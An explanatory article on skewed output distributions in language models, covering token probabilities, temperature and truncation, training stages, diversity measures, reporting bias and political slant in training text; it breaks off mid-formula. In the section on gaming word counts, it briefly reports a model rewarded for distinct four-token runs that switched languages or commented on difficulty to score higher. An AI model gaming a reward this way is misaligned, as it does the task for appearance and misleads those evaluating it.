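# Skewed output distributions in language models: which continuations are common, which are rare, and why

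## How a language model assigns probabilities to continuations

A language model is a computer program that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every text that could follow it, called a continuation. The probabilities of all the continuations of one prompt make up the model's output distribution. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by drawing from this distribution. Output distributions are very uneven, often in different ways from human writing. Some jokes, arguments and explanations appear often, while others that people use regularly, or that are just as correct, rarely appear.

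The opening figure of *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a chatbot answering five requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke, word for word: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" The model could produce other coffee jokes, and it gave five different ones when the prompt asked for five responses with their probabilities. Early chatbots repeated jokes too. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), 25 jokes made up about 90% of the puns that the researchers collected from ChatGPT, and the top four made up more than half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the repetition largely to training on human ratings, but explaining it starts with what it means for a joke to have a probability.

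### Tokens and the probability of a text

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. In an example from Raschka (2026), "The capital of Germany is" becomes the numbers 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. From these the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Here it would usually draw 19846, "Berlin". It then adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure.

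The softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(token i) = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score j) over all tokens j

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so one token can gain probability only if others lose it. Each probability is also above zero, so a model could in principle produce any text. It is therefore more useful to ask how often a model would produce a text than whether it could.

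To get the probability of a whole text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all the earlier tokens in view. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give this as the common left-to-right decomposition:

P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The product of the token probabilities shrinks fast as an answer gets longer. Even if every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003, so it would come up about once in 38,000 tries.

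With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. Models put most of their probability on a tiny part of these. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the size of that part with the branching factor, which is the number of equally likely tokens at each step that would give the same average uncertainty as the model's real distribution. Even a branching factor of 1.2 amounts to about 80 million equally likely texts over 100 tokens.

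The coffee joke is an exception because it is short and nearly every token in it is close to certain. A joke needs a probability of about 0.87 to have an even chance of coming up five times out of five. For a 16-token joke, that is about 0.99 per token. One-word answers can be just as skewed. The slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for varying model outputs, describe a model that answered "rock" in 99 of 100 games of rock paper scissors.

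### Classes of text

Almost every exact long text is therefore rare, even if it is ordinary. A claim that models rarely produce some argument has to be about all the texts that express it. The probability that a model produces the argument is the sum of the probabilities of those texts.

Suppose an argument can be worded in 100,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.000003. These probabilities add up to 0.3, so the argument appears in three answers out of ten, although a reader would be unlikely to see the same wording twice. If each wording were a thousand times less likely, the argument would appear in about one answer in 3,300, even though the probability of any single wording looks negligible in both cases.

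*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that confusing the probability of a wording with the probability of an answer leads to mistakes in multiple-choice tests. In the tests it examined, researchers take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020) gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA" among the options, "Canada" had the higher probability, because most of the probability of the correct answer was on wordings that were not among the options.

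One correction for competition between wordings divides each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:", which removes much of the penalty for an unusual wording. This raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings cannot change which option wins if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

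Measuring how common a class of continuations is also requires deciding which continuations belong to it. The 2023 paper groups "whirlpool bath", "bath" and "bathtub" together, which is reasonable for a question about how to submerge oneself in water but would be wrong for a plumber's catalogue. The boundaries are even less clear for arguments and framings, and a broad definition can make a class look common when a narrow one would make it look rare. Whether a frequency counts as low also depends on the reference distribution the outputs are compared with, such as human answers to the same question.

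### Why a class may be missing

An argument may be missing from a thousand sampled answers because the model gives it very little probability, because the sampling settings excluded it, or because the prompt gave no reason to include it. These causes require different remedies, and a researcher cannot distinguish them by counting outputs alone.

Each prompt has its own output distribution. The most likely answer to a request for one joke is one particular joke, whereas the most likely answer to a request for five is a list with some variety. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs averaged 1.83 for single-joke requests, 2.93 for requests for a list, and 3.01 for requests for a list with probabilities, so for jokes nearly all of the gain came from asking for several. Likewise, an argument missing from answers to one question may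 be easy to get by asking a different one.

### Temperature and truncation

Sampling settings change the probabilities before the program draws a token. One such setting is temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. By convention, at a temperature of 0 the program always picks the top token.

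Truncation discards the least likely tokens before each draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps the tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's.

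For illustration, suppose that only four tokens could follow "The weather today is cold and", with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 3 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| grey | 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| windy | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| bright | 0 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0 |

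"Wet" and "grey" have a combined probability of only 0.88, so top-p at 0.9 also keeps "windy" but drops "bright". Min-p at 0.2 would set the threshold at 0.13 and keep only "wet" and "grey". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes "bright" about fifteen times rarer, but it would still appear given enough samples. If truncation removes "bright", it would never appear, and neither would any text that needs a discarded token at some step.

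Engineers accept this loss because the tail also contains a lot of nonsense. Each continuation in the tail is improbable, but together they can hold much of the probability. When Holtzman, Buys and colleagues sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, the text drifted into incoherence because tens of thousands of poor tokens each had a small chance at every step. Searching for the most probable text worked no better, producing bland, looping passages. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) later proved that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text, though some of the discarded tokens may also have been good.

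Users of the newest models often cannot change the temperature, top-p or top-k. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature of its Kimi K2.6 model and fixes top-p at 0.95. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, customers who use that model through Amazon's cloud can only use a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.99 or higher, and cannot set top-k. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave out all three settings. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message limiting the temperature to its default of 1. However, the sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still sets all three, with the temperature at 0.

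Sampling settings probably matter less for chatbots than they did for GPT-2. Yang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after they were trained as assistants. At the start of an answer, the branching factor fell by up to a factor of ten, for instance from 12 to 1.2, so truncation has very little left to remove. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a study of book reviews and computer code, found that changing the sampling or the prompt was not enough to restore variety. The joke ratings above seem to conflict with this finding, most likely because the effect of a prompt depends on the task and on how much the new prompt changes the request.

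*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites measurements by Liu that also point to the model's own distribution. After preference training, the answers all had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Some of that agreement is presumably desirable, since a factual question may have only one right answer, but similar agreement is harder to defend for jokes or political arguments.

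### The stages of training

A chatbot's distribution is the product of several rounds of training, each of which adjusts the same model. The usual order is as follows.

1. Pretraining takes in web pages, papers, code and other text, and adjusts the model to raise the probability of each token that actually came next.
2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes in example prompts with example answers, and raises the probability of the tokens in those answers.
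3. Preference training takes in judgements, by people or by other models, of which of two answers is better, and makes answers like the preferred ones more likely relative to the others.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes in prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and raises the probability of the model's own answers that pass.

Preference training has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model to predict the judgements, then train the chatbot to produce responses that this model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a second model.

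Training stages use very different amounts of data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published every stage and its data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe for the next two stages, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, the base stages took about 47 days of computing and the later stages about nine.

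A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining but has not been fine-tuned. Researchers often compare it with the fine-tuned model to measure what fine-tuning changed. This comparison may understate the total effect of chatbot-style text if the base model has already been trained on some. Olmo 3's developers, for example, added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in it.

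In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on text it generates itself. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the procedure for Olmo 3 as two linked workloads, in which a generator samples answers and a trainer updates the model on them. The developers also filtered out prompts that the model already answered correctly too often, because it had little to learn from them. A correct answer that the generator never samples cannot earn a reward.

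## How a skew in outputs is measured

Whether a model's answers are skewed depends on the baseline. Suppose someone asks a model ten times whether a town should build a bypass, and it argues for the road seven times, against it twice and for a delay once. If a poll found 70% of residents in favour, 20% against and 10% for waiting, the answers match the poll exactly. Compared with an even spread over the three positions, they lean heavily towards the road. If the base model argued for the road four times and for each of the other positions three times, fine-tuning has made support for the road more common and the other two positions less common.

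### Reference distributions

Researchers mostly measure skew against one of four reference distributions: human answers, the training text, an even spread over correct answers, or the base model's outputs.

Comparing a model's outputs with human writing is a natural way to test whether the model represents people, but the result can depend on which people and texts are chosen. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared Harry Potter stories by five models with excerpts from a fan-fiction site, all between 200 and 250 words long. The models wrote complete stories on request, whereas the human excerpts came from work that fans had written for other fans. The human passages with no close counterpart among one model's stories contained more sentence fragments than the other human passages. The researchers acknowledge that such differences may partly reflect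 the mismatch between the two sets of texts.

The training text shows what a model could have learned, which can differ a lot from what people wrote. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, searched a web crawl used to train the OLMo 2 models for reviews from the book site Goodreads. For the books they could match, the crawl held about 132,000 of 16.1 million reviews, or 0.8%. The share was above 5% for a third of the books and below 0.1% for an eighth. A model could therefore reproduce its training text accurately and still misrepresent what readers thought of a particular book.

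For some questions with several correct answers, a model should give each answer equally often. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) includes a request to roll an imaginary six-sided die, where any frequency other than one sixth for each number is a skew. It also includes a request to name one Spanish-speaking country. Every such country is a correct answer, but it is less obvious that a model should name Equatorial Guinea as often as Mexico.

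Comparing a model with its base model isolates the effect of later training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from the Olmo 3 base model and from 12 models trained from it. A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, so the researchers measured variety once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained among correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% did, so most of the variety lost there had come from wrong answers.

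### Including a view and matching its share

A model's outputs can include every reasonable view without matching how common each view is among people. Majer and colleagues distinguish these two standards with terms from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues. Overton pluralism requires the outputs to include the whole range of reasonable answers, while distributional pluralism requires them to match how common each answer is in some population. A model that split 4, 3 and 3 on the bypass would meet the first standard but not the second. Sorensen and colleagues also define a third kind, steerable pluralism, which is a model's ability to answer like a particular group when a user asks it to.

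Matching the population's shares is a poor standard for many fringe views. If a tenth of the population believed a medical falsehood, a model that matched those shares would repeat it to one user in ten. Inclusion avoids this, but only if someone first decides which views are reasonable. Jain and colleagues warn that a model pushed to vary its answers to an encyclopaedia-style question could misrepresent historical events. Yang and colleagues likewise say that covering more of what people write is not automatically desirable.

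How much variety is desirable also depends on the task. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight categories and define a meaningful difference separately for each. A model should give the same answer every time it is asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country. It should always answer that 196 has nine divisors, though it could use different methods to get there. Riddles should differ in content, and advice about a Mother's Day present should reflect different points of view. A single variety score for all these tasks would penalise a model for being consistent at arithmetic.

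Even for a single question, the result depends on what the researcher counts. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviews 227 papers and identifies 15 concepts used to describe viewpoints in text. Sentiment is a positive or negative feeling, a stance is a position for or against something, and an argument gives premises for a conclusion. A text's sentiment can differ from its stance. For example, a resident who supports a proposed bypass might write angrily about traffic in the town centre, so a count of positive and negative texts could wrongly record that resident as an opponent.

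In the book reviews, the measured skew depends heavily on the unit being compared. Majer and colleagues grouped sentences that made similar points into "aspects", then grouped reviews that combined similar aspects into "perspectives". When they told Gemini 2.5 to write as different people, its reviews covered 97.9% of the aspects in the human reviews but only 33.8% of the perspectives. A separate sample of human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives.

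### Measures of spread

Some measures capture only how much the outputs differ from one another, while others compare them with an outside reference. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) calls the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic.

The simplest intrinsic measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and distinct-n is the proportion of n-grams that are different from one another:

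distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Long texts inevitably repeat common words, so they score lower. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also uses an adjusted version, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws:

expected number = V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^G)

Here G is the total number of n-grams and V is the vocabulary size raised to the power n. For 10,000 single tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number of distinct tokens is about 9,060, so the adjustment raises the score by about a tenth. For pairs of tokens, V is 2.5 billion and the expected number is almost exactly G, so the adjustment barely changes the score.

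A larger problem is that counting words cannot distinguish new ideas from new wording. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to write four sentences containing "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". In one set, the couple sometimes walked the dog and sometimes left it behind. In the other, they walked it in the park in every sentence, with the words in a different order. The second set scored as more varied, at 0.593 against 0.486, on a measure based on shared three-word runs.

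Word counts are also easy to game. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for producing distinct four-token runs while solving mathematics problems. The model often switched to another language or commented on how hard the problem was.

Embeddings are meant to capture meaning instead. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, average the distance over all pairs of answers to a prompt:

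mean distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs

For the bypass answers, the distance between two answers can be counted as 0 if they take the same position and 1 if they do not. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and 23 of those pairs combine different positions, so the mean distance is 23/45, or 0.51. A split of 5, 5 and 0 has a higher mean distance, 0.56, even though no answer takes the third position.

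The Vendi score converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers. One puts the similarity of every pair into a table, divides each entry by the number of answers, computes the table's eigenvalues λ (numbers that summarise how the answers group together), and takes the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × ln λ)

Under the same assumption, the eigenvalues are the shares of the three positions, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.802 and the score is exp(0.802), or about 2.2, so the ten answers are about as varied as 2.2 equally common positions. A setting called the order changes how much the rare answers count. Zhang and colleagues tested orders of 0.5, 1 and infinity, which for this split give scores of 2.6, 2.2 and 1.4. A reported effective number is hard to interpret without knowing the order and the embedding model used.

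Embeddings can place opposite views close together because they concern the same topic. Majer and colleagues found a case in which their method had grouped a sceptical remark about a book's place on reading lists with sentences that recommended the book. Entailment-based measures address this by having a classifier decide, for each pair, whether one text implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A simple version scores the pairs as −1, +1 and 0 and takes the average:

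entailment-based diversity = share of contradicting pairs − share of implying pairs

Counting contradictions between outputs gives the same weight to whether a couple walked in the morning or the evening as to whether to build a road. Contradictions may also come from incoherence rather than a real range of opinion. Karouzos and colleagues found that one Olmo 3 model still contradicted itself often on contested topics after its embedding diversity had fallen by 78%, and they could not tell which of the two was the cause.

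None of these spread measures shows which views are missing. Ten answers split 7, 2 and 1 get the same scores whether the seven support or oppose the bypass.

### Divergence and coverage

To find out which views are over- or under-represented, a researcher can sort the outputs into classes and compare their shares with a reference. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the model's distribution, Q is the reference distribution and M is the average of the two, then:

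divergence = ½ × sum of p × log2(p / m) + ½ × sum of q × log2(q / m)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It depends entirely on the classes, and common classes affect it more than rare ones.

Coverage is the share of the reference answers that the model reaches at all. Yang and colleagues define it with embeddings, so that nobody has to draw up classes in advance, and pair it with a second measure that they call the in-boundary rate:

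coverage = human answers with a model answer within distance r / all human answers

in-boundary rate = model answers with a human answer within distance r / all model answers

In their example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using it as a lash. The model's first answer matches two of the human answers and its second matches one, so it covers three of the four human answers, and coverage is 3/4. The lash matches no human answer, so only two of the model's three answers have a match, and the in-boundary rate is 2/3. A model that gave only a few very typical answers would have a high in-boundary rate and low coverage.

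The distance r is partly a choice. Yang and colleagues measured how far each human answer was from its 15th-nearest human neighbour and set r to the median of those distances. On the rope task, the models' coverage averaged 40% of what an equally large second sample of people achieved. It would have been 21% with r at the 25th percentile and 60% at the 75th. The models fell short of people at every setting, so the shortfall is more certain than its size. Coverage also requires only a single match, so a view that appears once counts as much as one that appears in half the answers.

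The table applies the measures to five possible sets of ten answers about the bypass, again treating answers with the same position as identical. It uses the poll in which 70% were for the bypass, 20% against and 10% for a delay.

| For, against, delay | Mean distance | Vendi score | Divergence from poll | Divergence from even spread | Positions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.11 | 3 of 3 |
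| 1, 2, 7 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 3 of 3 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.73 | 3.0 | 0.07 | under 0.01 | 3 of 3 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 2 of 3 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2 of 3 |

The last row is closer to the poll than the 4, 3, 3 split is, although it contains no mention of a delay. A low divergence is therefore not enough for someone concerned about minority views, and it makes sense to report coverage as well.

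### Rare answers and small samples

All these measures rely on samples, and small samples often miss rare answers. If a framing has probability p, the chance that it is absent from n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. For a framing with a probability of 0.02, that chance is about 36% with 50 samples and 72% with the 16 samples per prompt that Karouzos and colleagues used. A researcher would need 149 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the framing at least once.

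If a framing does not appear in 50 samples, its probability could still plausibly be as high as 6%. Majer and colleagues generated 100 reviews per book in their main comparison, because by then new reviews had mostly stopped adding new content. That is a reasonable way to judge typical content, but a remark that a model makes in 1% of its reviews would be missing from 37% of sets of 100.

Samples of human answers also miss rare ones, so 100% is the wrong benchmark for coverage. Yang and colleagues therefore held back a second human sample of the same size as the model's. On the rope task, this second sample covered 89% of the first human sample, while the models covered 35% on average. Because the sample sizes were equal, they cannot explain the gap. Much rarer outputs are impractical to count and must be estimated in other ways.

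### Agreement between scores, people and model judges

Measures of wording and meaning can give opposite results. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories by the Olmo 3 base model with stories by a version trained to reason before answering. The adjusted distinct-n score, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Together, the scores suggest that the trained model was telling similar stories in different words, which the distinct-n score alone would not show.

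A broader comparison found moderate agreement between three measures of diversity. Chen and colleagues scored 5,809 sets of ten answers using n-grams, embeddings and a language model's diversity ratings from 1 to 5. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the n-gram score and 0.55 with the embedding score, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The n-gram and embedding scores had a correlation of 0.65 with each other. The scores apparently measure different things. Random error does not explain the disagreement, because each score ranked the tested models and methods almost identically on two random halves of the prompts.

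Embeddings usually match human judgement better than vocabulary measures do. Jain and colleagues had 11 people decide whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. The correlation with the majority vote was 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.78 for embeddings. For questions with one correct answer, these fell to 0.25 and 0.43, presumably because both scores are affected by changes in wording that people ignored. Language models did best when the researchers told them which differences mattered for each kind of task, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.94. The test was small, with 15 pairs per category, and GPT-4o wrote every answer.

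Nonsensical text can also score high on variety. When Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the words in each sentence, the score based on three-word sequences rose from 80 to 97 out of 100, while the embedding-based Vendi score hardly changed. But grammatical sentences that made no sense raised the mean embedding distance from 27 to 42 on the same scale. A variety score is therefore hard to interpret without a check on quality, such as Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of correct answers.

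Model judges also make errors. Zhang and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to choose the more diverse of two sets, and it chose the second set 87% of the time, even when they randomly swapped the order. They then had it rate each set separately five times and averaged the ratings. The preferences from these averages agreed with those of human annotators 80.6% of the time. The five annotators agreed only moderately among themselves, with a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

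The choice of judge also matters, more for diversity than for other qualities. In a test by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed closely on the novelty of individual answers, with a kappa of 0.82. Their kappa was 0.24 for the diversity of sets of answers, and Gemini's diversity ratings averaged 1.2 points higher on the five-point scale. Absolute diversity ratings from different judges are therefore hard to compare.

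People also find diversity harder to judge than quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human raters agreed with one another 91.6% of the time overall, and a model judge's verdicts matched theirs 89.9% of the time. The raters agreed much less about diversity than about quality. On diversity, the model's verdicts matched the raters' combined verdict slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another, but this comparison favors the model because combining the verdicts removes much of the disagreement between individuals.

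## What pretraining makes likely and unlikely

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the next token in its training text, so the best possible predictions depend on what that text contains. Suppose the phrase "the banana was" occurs 1,000 times, with "green" as the next word 300 times and "yellow" 100 times. A model keeps its average error lowest by giving "green" a probability of 0.3 and "yellow" a probability of 0.1, whatever colour most bananas are. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, calls these proportions the empirical next-token distribution:

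p(token | context) = count of the context followed by the token / count of the context

A model with no limits on what it can represent would do best by matching these proportions exactly. Part of a base model's skew therefore accurately copies the skew in its training text. The rest comes from the ways real models depart from that text.

### Facts that people leave unsaid

People seldom write down what their readers already know. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) that "green banana" appears about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google Books. Writers tend to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual or when it matters, for instance because the fruit is unripe. As a result, text overrepresents unusual facts and underrepresents obvious ones, which researchers call reporting bias.

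To measure the bias, Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours. They compared these ratings with the colour words that people write directly before the object's name. Writers left the colour out most often when it was easiest to guess. In Google Books, a colour word preceded 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts, but only 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. When a colour word did precede objects with one typical colour, the most frequent one was right for only 44% of them. The language models they tested did no better. The best version of GPT-2 was right for 40% of these objects, and the best version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, for 43%.

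Larger models did much better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that models gave to eleven colour words after the text "It is known that most bananas have the color". The table shows the results for objects with one typical colour when the prompt also included five worked examples. PaLM is a Google model from 2022, and the sizes of the GPT-3 versions are outside estimates. The correlations compare each model's ranking of the colours with people's ranking and with the ranking by frequency in Google Books.

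| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct colour | Correlation with people | Correlation with Google Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 44% | 0.44 | 1 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 32% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 54% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 82% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
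| PaLM | 62 billion | 73% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 81% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

As the models grew, their answers moved closer to people's judgements and eventually further from the counts. The largest models must have learned typical colours from something other than the word next to the noun. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have learned what "most" implies, since writers have little reason to put "most" before an unusual colour. Or the training text may state the typical colour in longer passages, which counts of two- and three-word phrases miss. The counts also come from Google Books, which is only a stand-in for the models' training text.

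Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on single-colour objects from 53% to 81%. A model may therefore be able to state an obvious fact when a prompt clearly asks for it, yet seldom mention it otherwise. In a story about a kitchen, it would presumably still write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", because people do.

Colours are a fairly easy case because each object has only a few candidates. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that it is more difficult to learn from text which events are likely, because rare events make news and ordinary ones do not. The earlier research it reviews found that models only partly correct for this. People can have the same difficulty. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals are consistent with the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

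Word choice also affects probability, even when the grammar is equally good. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested base models on sentences whose words ranged from common to rare, and every model gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words. The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 between the most common and the rarest group. If these are natural logarithms, each word became about 13 times less likely on average. Even a model that matched human text perfectly would show some drop, but the result suggests that an argument that needs technical vocabulary is less likely than one in everyday words, at least until the prompt has introduced the vocabulary.

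### The mix of sources

Which claims appear in training text also depends on who publishes a lot and lets others copy it. Newspapers often put their articles behind a paywall, while state media usually give theirs away. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied this effect for China in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They collected about 730,000 news articles that the government had scripted or that had appeared on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for teaching the thought of Xi Jinping. They then looked for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models.

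About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

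To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web documents. All three became more favourable to the Chinese government when answering in Chinese, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, both the original model and the version trained on random web documents answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

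Comparing kinds of news is the most informative part of this experiment because it separates the effect of the script from the effect of training on more Chinese text. The size of the effect is harder to apply to other models. Articles grouped together at the end of training may have a larger effect than the same articles scattered through trillions of tokens, and commercial developers do not publish their training text.

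For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine raters, who saw both answers in the same language without labels, judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%. In an audit of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of a language, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. Newer models gave similar results when the researchers repeated the audits at publication. Other causes, including the sincere views of people who write in each language, could produce a difference between languages, but they would not easily explain the effect of the scripted articles on Llama 2.

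In mostly English text, the political imbalance is smaller but consistent. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to classify samples of documents from several training sets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Over 90% were neutral. In Olmo 3's main pretraining text, 3.8% of documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. The ratio was 2.3 in the text used to train Falcon 2 and 2.6 in the Pile, which was used to train the Pythia models. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in both validation tests.

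Left-leaning documents also dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. The overall ratio may therefore be a poor guide to which arguments are common on a given subject.

Ceron and colleagues compared the political positions in the models' training text with those in their answers. They gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers to each version. Across eight policy areas, such as migration and social welfare, the two sets of positions had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation for Pythia, 0.66, was not statistically significant.

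The high average is weaker evidence than it seems because each correlation rests on only eight points and the pretraining texts resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match Pythia's training text almost as well as Falcon's own. The results are what one would expect if models copied the balance of their training text, but they do not show that a different balance would have produced different answers, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge.

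Comparisons between models from different countries face a similar problem. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects which text the model is trained on, which languages it supports and how its answers are moderated, all at the same time. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may make up an unusually large share of its training data. The mix of training data also changes over time, partly because newer web crawls include text that models wrote.

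### Rare sentences

Even with the text fixed, models learn some of its proportions better than others. Testing this is difficult because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided the problem by building artificial languages. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output distribution as the language. They could then compute the exact probability of any sentence in it. Next they trained new models on a million sentences sampled from this language, and tested them on 500,000 others. For each sentence they calculated:

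error = log(model's probability) − log(true probability)

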